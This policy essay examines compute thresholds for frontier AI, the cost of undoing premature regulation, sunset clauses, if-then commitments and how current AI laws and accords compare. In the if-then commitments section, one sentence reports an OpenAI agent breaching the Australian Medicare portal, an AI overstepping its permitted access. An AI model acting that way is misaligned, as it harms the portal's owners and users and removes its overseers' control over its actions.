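This plan works only if dangerous models need large clusters and models below the threshold are harmless. Better algorithms undermine both conditions. Each time the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls, governments have to lower the threshold and monitor smaller clusters. If this continues until one consumer graphics card is enough, control through compute will no longer work. Distributed training, which splits one training run across many sites, could end it sooner. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state trying to cheat might combine clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might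 have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

For this reason, Barnett would also restrict research that makes AI more efficient. He thinks a halt of more than a few months would probably need some such restrictions. He also lists 15 ways governments could lose control and rates how reversible each one is. He gives his worst rating, "almost impossible" to reverse, to algorithmic progress and to the creation or release of a dangerous model. He rates the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse, along with some political obstacles, such as society's dependence on AI. He considers other political obstacles reversible, such as a state's refusal to accept inspections.

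Barnett concludes that governments should act early because nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return is. This is the weakest step in his argument, because that point may be decades away or already past, and early action achieves little in either case. Acting early is still sensible if it costs little, but Barnett only asserts that his proposals have "relatively small costs". That is plausible for tracking chips, but restricting research would cost much more, because the discoveries that help someone train a dangerous model also make useful AI cheaper.

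His definition of danger is broad and includes any model that someone could modify to help build a catastrophic one. Governments using this definition might have to stop training on the basis of predictions, before any model had caused serious harm.

### Wider access and a better frontier

Falling compute requirements do not remove every advantage of size. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects that happen together. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance as its cost falls. The performance effect lets everyone get more from the same budget, including the developers who already have the most. In their notation,

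p = fₐ(fₕ(i)),

where i is the money a developer invests in compute, fₕ converts money into operations, fₐ converts operations into performance, and p is the result. Both functions improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Because chips also get cheaper, the cost of a given model falls faster than the computing power it requires. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Combined with an efficiency gain of 3 times a year, this cuts the cost by a factor of about 4.2 each year, so a 1,000-fold fall takes 4.8 years instead of the 6.3 it would take from efficiency gains alone.

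Suppose that a leading company can use 10^26 operations to train a model and a university can use 10^23. After a 10-fold efficiency gain, the university can train a model that used to require 10^24, and the company can train one that would have required 10^27. The university has gained a capability the company already had, but the company still has 1,000 times as much computing power and will probably be the first to discover the next capability.

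Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Governments and companies can also use the time between a leader's discovery and its spread to prepare defences. The largest developers have tended to widen their lead by spending more and publishing less about their methods. In 2019 OpenAI described in some detail how it built GPT-2, but in 2023 it revealed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4.

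This advantage has limits. If a capability has a ceiling, smaller developers eventually reach it and the leader gains nothing by being ahead. A better model also doesn't always help the defender, since even a very capable protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design. Some dangerous tools may never need a large cluster. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, took about 10^20 operations to train, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold.

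### More computation at the time of use

A model can also improve after training if it spends longer on each question. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimates that 10 times more computation at the time of use often helps about as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. His rule of thumb counts each factor of 10 at the time of use as 0.7 of a factor of 10 in training. A model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times the normal computation per question would then perform as if its developer had trained it with

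10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 operations.

The developer would stay below every legal threshold and still have a system comparable to those above them. Lawmakers could set a lower threshold for models trained to make good use of extra thinking time, but Ord notes that this would complicate the law. Counting the computation used when a model runs would be harder still, because regulators would have to monitor what people do with a model as well as who trains it.

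Longer thinking helps most with mathematics, programming and other tasks where a computer can check the answer, and many methods stop improving after a certain point. It also requires extra computation on every task, which anyone using open or stolen weights has to pay for, so those weights become less valuable and less dangerous. Using it on a large scale would require a big cluster, which governments might already be monitoring. Control of large data centres may therefore remain largely effective, even though training thresholds become somewhat less so.

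### Evidence that control may last longer

If some efficiency gains appear only in very large training runs, small developers benefit less than the usual estimates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing well-known improvements from small language models and measuring how much compute each had saved. Together, these improvements gave less than a 10-fold efficiency gain. Adding others from the literature brought the total to under 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 in Ho's 2024 study.

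The researchers could explain more of the gain when they considered scale. The transformer was 7.9 times more efficient than the older LSTM design at an easy performance target and 29 times more efficient at a harder one. By extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, they could explain a gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. For someone training at a very small scale, algorithms had improved perhaps 20-fold, which is less than hardware improves in ten years.

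Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute could therefore also slow algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies an earlier version of their results to policy. With training runs held at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. At that pace a 1,000-fold gain takes almost 11 years, so a hard cap on the size of training runs would stay effective longer than people had assumed, with less need to restrict research. Letting training runs grow while trying to slow research would work worse than expected, because larger runs make the best methods easier to spot.

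The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the results for large models depend on a long extrapolation. They also left out better data and everything developers have learned since 2023, which may explain why MIRI measured a much faster fall. MIRI's figures come from a period when leading companies kept training stronger models that others could learn from. Under a cap, followers could still catch up with the best existing model, but they would have no stronger new models to copy, so the catch-up rate might drop.

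Secrecy may also slow the spread of efficiency gains. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. At the frontier, training compute explained 80–90% of performance. But among small models from major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, and shared methods contributed about as much to this fall as company-specific techniques did. If about half of the gain comes from private techniques, outsiders can't learn how to reproduce all of it from published work.

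But the fall was close to 8,000-fold when small developers were included, so many of them found efficient methods anyway. Secrets also leak when staff change jobs, and followers can copy some of the results through distillation. Mertens and colleagues relied on uncertain compute estimates for closed models and excluded reasoning models. They also found that models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40, which is another reason not to treat training compute as a precise measure of danger.

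### Would a cap on compute stop new ideas?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computing power used in the original experiments behind 36 innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the computation used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, a standard AI chip. A quarter needed hardware for testing but very little computation. Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

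The count leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and methods that companies keep secret. It also weights every innovation equally, although two changes accounted for most of the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' results. That imbalance doesn't support the case for caps, though, because one of the two changes was the transformer. Its inventors used a single machine with eight chips, each much weaker than an H100.

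A cap may therefore limit how much developers gain from a new method without preventing anyone from inventing it. Researchers could keep finding methods whose full benefit appears only in a large training run. If a government then lifted the cap, or a rival ignored it, capabilities might jump. Among innovations that needed substantial computation, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett expects that by 2028 a typical one could take about 1,000 H100s, so a cap at that level might slow progress more than it would have in the past.

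### Which powers shrink and which may last

| Power | What weakens it | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out dangerous models with a fixed threshold | Better algorithms and data, longer thinking | Months to a few years, unless lawmakers update the threshold |
| Stopping small groups from reproducing a known capability | Falling compute needs, cheaper chips, published weights | Shrinks every year |
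| Tracking chips already sold | Smuggling, sales to many small buyers | Hard to regain once lost |
| Tracking new chips | New manufacturers in other countries | As long as only a few factories can make them |
| Overseeing the largest clusters | Distributed training, ceilings on performance | As long as the best models need the most compute |

The last two powers look the most durable. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so better AI algorithms do not quickly weaken control of chip production. Better algorithms can also make large clusters more valuable, since their owners benefit from the performance effect too. But these powers belong mainly to the few governments with big data centres or chip factories on their territory, above all the United States. Other countries would need an agreement with those governments to share them.

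For a government that does oversee the largest clusters, the amount of warning depends on how much compute followers have and how quickly training requirements fall. If a follower has a thousandth of the leader's compute, the government has 6.3 years of warning at the slowest rate in the table of falling requirements and 1.7 years at the fastest. A well-funded follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs only about two years to catch up at the slowest rate and seven months at the fastest. The lags already measured for open-weight models are mostly between three and seven months, closer to the estimate for the fastest rate. An agency could therefore have years to prepare for amateurs training a dangerous model from scratch, but only months before a rival company trained one and perhaps published it.

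## How hard is it to undo a premature rule?

As the computing power needed for dangerous models falls, governments have a reason to act before they lose control. The main worry about acting early is that the rule may be wrong and hard to undo. A legislature can repeal a law in a day, but repeal does not refund what companies spent on compliance, bring back firms that closed, or make up for the research that nobody did in the meantime. In Pindyck's pollution example, acting early was better than waiting only if repeal could recover more than about 75% of the rule's cost.

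### What repeal does not restore

Repealing a rule ends recurring compliance costs, such as an auditor's yearly fee, but firms can't recover money already spent on things like a record-keeping system that nobody needs any more. A firm that left the market can come back if its owners still have the staff and money.

Lost research is harder to recover and to detect. In a paper on state AI laws, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the long-run harm of regulation consists of the projects and products that never appear, but it does not measure them. Economists can't count inventions that were never made, so they estimate the loss by comparing an industry before and after a rule, ideally alongside a similar industry that the rule did not affect.

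A rule can also create groups with an interest in keeping it. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that regulatory systems are stickier and more path-dependent than people expect, so the first choice limits which later ones are practical. For example, officials build careers on enforcing a rule, and companies that have paid to comply may want their rivals to pay too.

### Medical implants after 1990

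The best evidence on how an industry recovers comes from a change in legal liability rather than a regulation. In the late 1980s, jaw implants began to fail in large numbers. The leading producer, Vitek, went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Similar lawsuits followed over silicone breast implants. Implants brought the big chemical companies little revenue, so many stopped supplying all implant makers, including those whose devices had caused no trouble.

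*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares US patents for implants with those for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. It fell much more among American firms than among foreign ones, which had easier access to other suppliers, so a general loss of interest in implants is unlikely to explain the result. Patenting fell among firms of every size, and the decline included the most frequently cited patents.

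Congress took eight years to fix the problem. Senators blocked bills in 1992 and 1994, and President Clinton vetoed another in 1996. The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998 exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting then took four to five years to catch up with patenting for other devices. It never rose above its old relative level to make up for the lost years, so Galasso and Luo conclude that the missing inventions were lost rather than just delayed. They call the evidence on the recovery suggestive, because implant makers had also been finding new suppliers and offering them better insurance.

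By a rough calculation, most of the loss came from the slow repeal rather than the slow recovery. If patenting stayed 36% below normal for the eight years before Congress acted and then recovered steadily over the next four and a half, the industry would have lost about 3.7 years' worth of normal patenting, nearly four-fifths of it during those eight years.

Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but this does not fully count the benefits of fewer faulty implants. Higher liability does not always reduce innovation. Two earlier studies, one by the same researchers, found that on average it was associated with more research or patenting, partly because companies worked on safer designs. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), a follow-up on medical devices, found that lawsuits reduced the number of new products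 in the affected categories but did not slow patenting.

The implant case was severe because a few large suppliers could easily drop a small, risky group of customers. Galasso and Luo think the same could happen in AI. If a law made the developer of a general-purpose model liable for whatever a medical start-up built with it, the developer might stop serving medical start-ups. Repealing the law would let the developer serve them again, but some would have closed by then.

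### Apps after the EU's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how companies use personal data, took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%.

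The apps that left had only about 3.3% of the market, so users probably lost little from their departure. The fall in new apps mattered more, because developers cannot reliably predict which apps will succeed, and the fall therefore removed future successes as well as failures. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run, consumers lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

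Withdrawn apps are fairly easy to restore, since the developer usually still has the code. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. Repeal might bring some of these apps back, but it could not recover the apps that nobody wrote or the experience their developers would have gained.

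The study's main weakness is that it has no control group. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38% to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues think the law had effects worldwide, but something else may have changed in the app market at the same time. The number of new apps also began to fall before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the market may have been maturing.

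Other evidence also suggests that the law was the cause. Apps that requested sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that did not (29.7% against 15.6%). The number of new apps fell by about half in Apple's store too. The law may also have achieved some of its aim. The share of new apps requesting sensitive permissions fell from about 50% to 44%, though part of that fall continued an earlier trend.

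The GDPR is still in force, so the study cannot show how quickly app development would recover after a repeal. It is also a weaker guide to California's and New York's frontier AI laws, which apply to a handful of very large developers and are unlikely to drive out thousands of small firms. A law that covers every business using AI to make decisions about people is more like the GDPR.

### Nuclear power and digital recorders

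Critics of early regulation often cite nuclear power. In Winter and Bullock's summary of the argument, heavy regulation arguably deprived society of cheap, clean energy, and air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people who would have lived longer if nuclear power had replaced fossil fuels. That conclusion depends on how much regulation contributed to the industry's decline. American regulators tightened their rules during the 1970s, but electricity demand was also growing more slowly and interest rates were rising. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

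Nuclear power is better evidence that a country can struggle to rebuild an industry. The two reactors added to the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, partly because few American companies and workers had recent experience building reactors. But the rules were not premature, since regulators added many of them after utilities were already running commercial reactors. The case mainly shows the danger of letting rules accumulate.

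Winter and Bullock's example of a premature rule is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. It required digital audio recorders to include a system that prevented copies of copies, and made manufacturers pay royalties on recorders and blank media. Personal computers made the Act largely obsolete almost at once. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that it did not cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, which copied its music from a computer.

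The Act is good evidence that lawmakers predict technology badly, but weak evidence that their mistakes do lasting damage, because digital music grew anyway, mostly on devices the Act didn't cover. Congress has never repealed it, perhaps because so few people would gain from repeal.

### AI rules weakened, delayed or repealed

Governments have so far found AI rules fairly easy to undo.

| Rule | What happened | Time from adoption to reversal | Position in December 2026 |
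|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI, October 2023 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Under 15 months | No longer in force |
| California's SB 1047 | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | It never became law | The narrower SB 53 has applied since January 2026 |
| Colorado's AI Act, May 2024 | Legislators postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 | 24 months | A narrower law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
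| High-risk duties in the EU's AI Act, June 2024 | The EU postponed them in July 2026 | 25 months | They start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

President Biden's executive order required federal agencies to study AI's risks and developers to report very large training runs. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, without needing a vote in Congress. Three days later, according to the Cato Institute, he ordered a new plan to strengthen American dominance in AI. Part of Biden's order survived in California and New York, which adopted its reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. But the government lost the reports it would have received in the meantime, and a later order cannot recover them.

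SB 1047 was vetoed, so it is an example of stopping a rule rather than undoing one. The veto left California free to regulate, but the bill's supporters lost a year and some of its contents. SB 53, for example, kept the duty to publish safety plans but dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down.

Colorado's law came closest to a full repeal. It would have required businesses that used AI in important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to run risk-management programmes, assess their systems' impact every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state, and the US Justice Department intervened in the case. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement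 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

Senators then introduced a replacement on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May after final votes of 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law relies on notices, record-keeping and human review. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that Colorado never implemented the 2024 law, and that its narrower successor still applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits.

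Businesses are already trying to delay the replacement. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the new duties. He also complains that the state has published no estimate of compliance costs. Without one, nobody can say how much of the cost a second repeal would recover.

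The EU took about eight months to amend its AI Act. The European Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have started. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the change as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments also tightened the law by adding prohibitions and giving the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI, remain in place.

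These cases weaken the claim that an early AI rule is bound to become permanent. But in Colorado and the EU, lawmakers acted before the main duties began, when few officials or companies had organized their work around them. Nobody has yet tried to undo a major AI law that companies have followed for years. The GDPR may be a better guide to how hard that would be. The Commission also proposed changes to EU data and privacy rules, which were still going through the legislature when the AI amendments passed in June 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026). That package is broader, though, which may explain its slower progress.

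Late reversals also penalise companies that prepare early. A bank that spent 2025 setting up impact assessments for Colorado's original law may never need some of them, while a competitor that did nothing saved the money. After seeing that, more companies may put off complying with the next rule, even if it is a good one.

### When federal law overrides the states

A state that repeals its own AI law can pass another one later, unless Congress preempts it. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, so Congress can block existing state rules and prevent states from writing new ones. The bipartisan House draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The Senate draft that Stan describes would also override state AI laws, but it would impose a duty of care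 on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Congress had passed neither by early December 2026.

Supporters of preemption also have a reasonable argument about irreversibility. The Cato Institute warns of a "Sacramento Effect", in which companies design their products to meet California's rules, so one state's mistake spreads across the country. The implant case partly supports them, because a federal law that limited claims under state law probably helped the industry recover. But that law protected only one group of suppliers and left the companies that designed and made the implants liable.

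Broad preemption reduces the number of governments that can respond to new evidence. Suppose a serious danger comes to light next year, with a 30% chance that Congress responds in time and a 60% chance that at least one large state does. If the two chances are independent, the chance of some response is 72% without preemption and 30% with it. A state's response might be weaker than a federal one, but the Sacramento Effect would extend its reach. The Senate draft could still be an improvement if its new federal power to block models raised the chance of a federal response above 72%.

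Preemption may also be harder to reverse than the laws it overrides. Colorado replaced its AI law within two weeks of introducing the replacement bill, whereas Congress took almost six years from the first failed bill to pass a law protecting implant suppliers. If Congress preempted state AI laws without a time limit, states would have to wait for Congress to reverse the preemption.

A three-year federal bar on state AI laws is much easier to reverse, because preempted state laws are usually not repealed and can apply again when the bar ends. But AI models could advance a lot in that time, and states might lose the staff they hired to enforce their laws. States also could not recover the incident reports they would have received during those years.

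### Sunset clauses and review dates

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Like the prospect of repeal in Pindyck's example, an expiry date can make more of a rule's cost recoverable by discouraging permanent investments. Suppose a company can buy a compliance system for $10 million or rent one for $1.5 million a year. If the rule is permanent, the company buys. If the rule is set to expire after three years, the company can rent until then for $4.5 million. It saves $5.5 million if legislators let the rule lapse. If they renew it, the company has to buy the system and ends up spending $4.5 million more than if it had bought at the start. Renting is cheaper on average only if the rule has more than a 45% chance of lapsing.

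A sunset clause can shorten the time a rule is in force, but it cannot recover the research that people fail to do in that time. If the implant suppliers' extra liability had ended automatically after three years, the industry would have lost about 1.9 years' worth of patenting instead of 3.7, assuming the recovery took as long. For AI, even three years covers several generations of models, so a rule that stopped a developer from building a model could still do lasting damage.

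Laws can also expire by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, lapsed for about six weeks during the government shutdown in autumn 2025, although Congress had not decided it was no longer needed. The House AI draft would extend it through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech.

Sunset clauses suit expensive rules whose absence does little permanent harm, but they are risky for rules meant to prevent an irreversible release. If a disclosure rule lapsed for six weeks, regulators would miss some reports but could start collecting them again afterwards. A developer could legally publish dangerous weights if a ban on publishing them lapsed for that long, and nobody could recall the copies.

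For a rule of that kind, a review date is safer than a sunset clause because the law stays in force while legislators reconsider it. California's SB 53, for example, requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year. But legislators can ignore the recommendations, so a review date is less likely than a sunset clause to remove a bad rule.

Colorado instead made its lenient enforcement temporary. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must give the company 60 days' notice to fix it before taking legal action. Companies therefore have three years to learn how the law works before enforcement becomes stricter, unless legislators extend the notice requirement.

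## Can governments keep the option to regulate without using it yet?

Expiry and review dates limit the damage from a rule that a legislature has already passed. Under Winter and Bullock's proposal, called radical optionality, a government would avoid that damage by holding back restrictive rules until it knows it needs them. Meanwhile, it would spend heavily on information, staff and testing so that it could regulate quickly and competently.

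The case that Winter and Bullock published in April 2026 rests on four assumptions:

- Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, has a real chance of arriving within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to govern it.
- A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
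- The institutions that could provide this oversight take years to build.

They do not defend the first assumption, which others have debated at length. Their argument depends most on the fourth, because a government that could build a regulator in a week would not need to prepare. None of the four is about what spreads while the government prepares. For example, their measures would help protect a model's weights from theft but would not stop a developer from publishing them.

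### What governments would do now

Winter and Bullock would start by requiring companies to disclose information. Transparency duties make companies publish it, while reporting duties make them send it to an agency, which can receive details that would be risky to publish. The Biden administration proposed a reporting duty for the most advanced models. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

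They would then add independent audits and protect employees who report dangers. California's SB 53 protects only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. A bipartisan Senate bill would protect anyone at an AI company who tells a government agency about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the company has broken no law. This difference matters because, as Winter and Bullock point out, a company could probably have legally released a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview without warning.

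Governments would also hire more experts than they need today, perhaps with a reserve of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency. They would pay for more testing of models. The US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets about a tenth of the funding of its British counterpart. Governments would also write security standards for AI labs, possibly making compliance a condition of federal contracts.

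Finally, an agency rather than a statute would define which models count as frontier models. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, DeepSeek built a leading model with a final training run that apparently cost less than $6 million.

### Do these measures cost innovation almost nothing?

Winter and Bullock claim that the burden on AI companies would be negligible and that taxpayers would bear the real cost. They argue this for each measure but do not estimate what it would cost companies.

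The claim is most convincing for reporting. The companies that the Biden-era proposal would have covered asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. Winter and Bullock concede that audits are a heavier burden and that whistleblower protection could bring a few frivolous lawsuits. The claim looks weakest for security. The standards would be formally voluntary, but a company could hardly refuse them if its government contracts depended on compliance. Strong protection against foreign spies would probably also let fewer researchers work directly with the model weights, which would slow their work.

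Companies may also delay investment if they know that heavy rules may come but not which ones, like the firm in Dixit and Pindyck's example that waited to see the price of widgets. Winter and Bullock do not count this effect. *The FTC After Slaughter* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, similarly argues that companies may give up long-term investments because they cannot predict the rules of federal agencies whose policies now follow each new president. A government could reduce this effect by announcing in advance what would lead it to act.

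### What makes the option usable

To use the option to regulate later well, a government needs information about what models can do, staff who can interpret it, legal authority to act and a rule for deciding when. The events of June 2026 show what can happen when officials have authority but no published rule.

Early that month, an executive order set up a voluntary 30-day window for security agencies to examine the models most capable of hacking before their release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch. Three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to order the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national worldwide, which in practice forced Anthropic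 to cut off everyone.

*How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) describes the order as unilateral and opaque. Officials had information, because Anthropic had briefed the government for two months. But by the company's account, the order did not explain the security concern. The government had published no standard that the models had failed, and the order appeared to single out one company even though competitors may have had similar models. Within days, a large group of cybersecurity experts protested that the order had harmed efforts to defend computer systems.

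The order took effect quickly because Anthropic ran both models on servers it controlled. The same order would have achieved little if the models' weights had been downloadable. The order also shows that a government does not always need years to act, since a broad old law may already give it enough power. But the government had no way to show that this was the right moment to use that power.

### Lead time

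If an authority takes two years to build, a government has to start two years before it needs it, and nobody knows when that will be. Suppose that in any given year there is a probability h that a danger requiring the authority appears, and that the authority takes L years to build. A government that starts today will be too late with a probability of

1 − (1 − h)^L.

If h, the chance that the danger appears in a given year, is 20%, a government that starts preparing now and needs two years has a 36% chance of being too late. If it needs only six months, the chance is about 11%. A government that needs two years but waits for the danger to appear before it starts will be two years late. Open-weight models mostly trail closed ones by three to seven months, so if the danger first appeared in a closed model, people could have been downloading a similar one for 17 to 21 months before the government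 was ready.

How much preparation helps depends on which step takes longest. If passing a law takes 12 months, hiring staff 9 and setting up secure testing 6, a government that does these one after another needs 27 months. A government that already has the staff and testing in place needs 12, and hiring more people won't shorten that because only the law remains to be passed.

This is a problem for radical optionality. Winter and Bullock want agencies to have flexible authorities, but they stress that their specific proposals do not include weighty powers over companies. Congress would therefore still have to pass a law before an agency could restrict a model, unless some older power applied. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023 to argue against blocking state AI laws too early, but the figure also suggests that a well-informed agency might wait a long time for permission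 to act.

Lead time also limits how much a government should spend. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount, because even a 5% chance of "some positive impact" on so important a transition would justify the cost. That depends on the size of the impact. Suppose that the chance of a danger appearing is 5% a year, that preparation brings the rule forward by 15 months, and that the danger does $20 billion of harm a year until the rule takes effect. Each year of readiness is then worth

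0.05 × 1.25 × $20 billion = $1.25 billion.

That would pay for a very large testing agency. If the harm were a thousand times greater, the sum would be too, so Winter and Bullock are right that the stakes can justify unusual spending. But money spent on a measure that does not shorten the delay or improve the rule is wasted, however high the stakes.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a rule that takes effect only when a specified condition occurs. For example, if an independent test finds that a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help, a statute might bar the developer from publishing the weights until a regulator agrees. Winter and Bullock mention such rules as one way to keep regulation flexible. The rules would also remove the legislative bottleneck, because the legislature would already have voted.

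Such a commitment places little burden on developers if the condition never occurs. It also gives the legislature a definite decision to make later, which Adner and Levinthal thought an option requires. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive cap on the technology's level works similarly, though their regulator revises it continually.

The condition has to be met early enough for the response to take effect before the danger begins. Suppose that models gain 12 points a year on a hacking test, that the danger begins at 100 points, and that a restriction takes six months to take effect after a test result. The rule should start at 94 points. If progress doubles to 24 points a year, it should start at 88. A lower starting point also means more false alarms, since some models that reach it will be harmless. Nobody knows the danger level this precisely, so legislators would have to choose how many false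 alarms to accept.

Someone also has to check whether the condition has occurred. Developers who test their own models have a reason to test less thoroughly. Even an honest developer can be slow. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to record its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal.

Anthropic's pause commitment shows another weakness. The company made it in 2023 and dropped it in February 2026 without ever having paused under it, so nobody will find out whether the company would have done so.

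A company has most reason to withdraw such a promise when it expects to have to keep it. Suppose a company would lose 100 units by pausing alone and 20 units, through lost trust, by withdrawing the promise beforehand. If it cares only about its own losses, it will withdraw the promise once it thinks the chance of having to pause is above 20%. As the danger became more likely, the company would therefore withdraw a promise that had seemed reliable when the danger was remote.

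Anthropic may not have reasoned this way. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping alone helps nobody. If he was right, the company had learned that its promise was badly designed, and correcting it was reasonable. Either way, others could not rely on a commitment the company was free to rewrite. A law binding every developer would meet Kaplan's objection, at least within one country, and changing it would require a legislative vote.

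### How today's rules compare

None of the main instruments for frontier AI meets all four requirements.

| Instrument | Information | Staff | Authority to stop a model | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Published safety plans and incident reports | Limited capacity for sensitive material | None | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Detailed plans and model reports | AI Office, which struggles to hire experts | Yes, under the Act | Partly, as developers set their own risk limits |
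| White House accord | Reports to each company's board | Company teams and auditors | None | None |

The state laws are useful mainly for gathering information, and they add less of it than they seem to. Winter and Bullock observe that the laws essentially require companies to produce documents they were already producing voluntarily. This helps explain why the laws cost so little. The duty to report incidents adds more, since companies might otherwise have stayed silent.

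Anthropic changed its policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law requires a large developer to explain any major change to its safety plan, but does not require the plan to include a promise to pause. California could therefore learn that a developer had dropped such a promise, but could not make the developer keep it.

The EU's code of practice calls for much more detail. A developer that follows it writes a safety framework and a separate report on how each model complies, though the developer does not always have to send these to the AI Office. The developer also defines in advance which risks it would accept, which is close to an if-then commitment. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. On paper, the EU therefore has the most usable option. Its main disadvantage is that most frontier developers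 are in the United States, so European officials may find it harder to learn what is happening inside those companies.

The White House accord calls for internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. For now, the accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

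In December the companies agreed on dates. Besides the internal team and the auditor, Stan lists a timetable for technical controls, also due by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for those controls, due by 31 January 2027. The wording about the board is softer, since each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

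Outsiders will be able to check whether the companies meet most of these deadlines, which is better than a promise with no date. But a company could meet all of them without showing that its controls work, and it would have chosen its own auditor. Wilf-Townsend cites a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat by Esther Duflo and colleagues, who found that auditors systematically underreported pollution when the factories chose and paid them. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them better, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. Illinois, whose law requires yearly independent audits, could adopt similar rules, and so could the companies that signed the accord.

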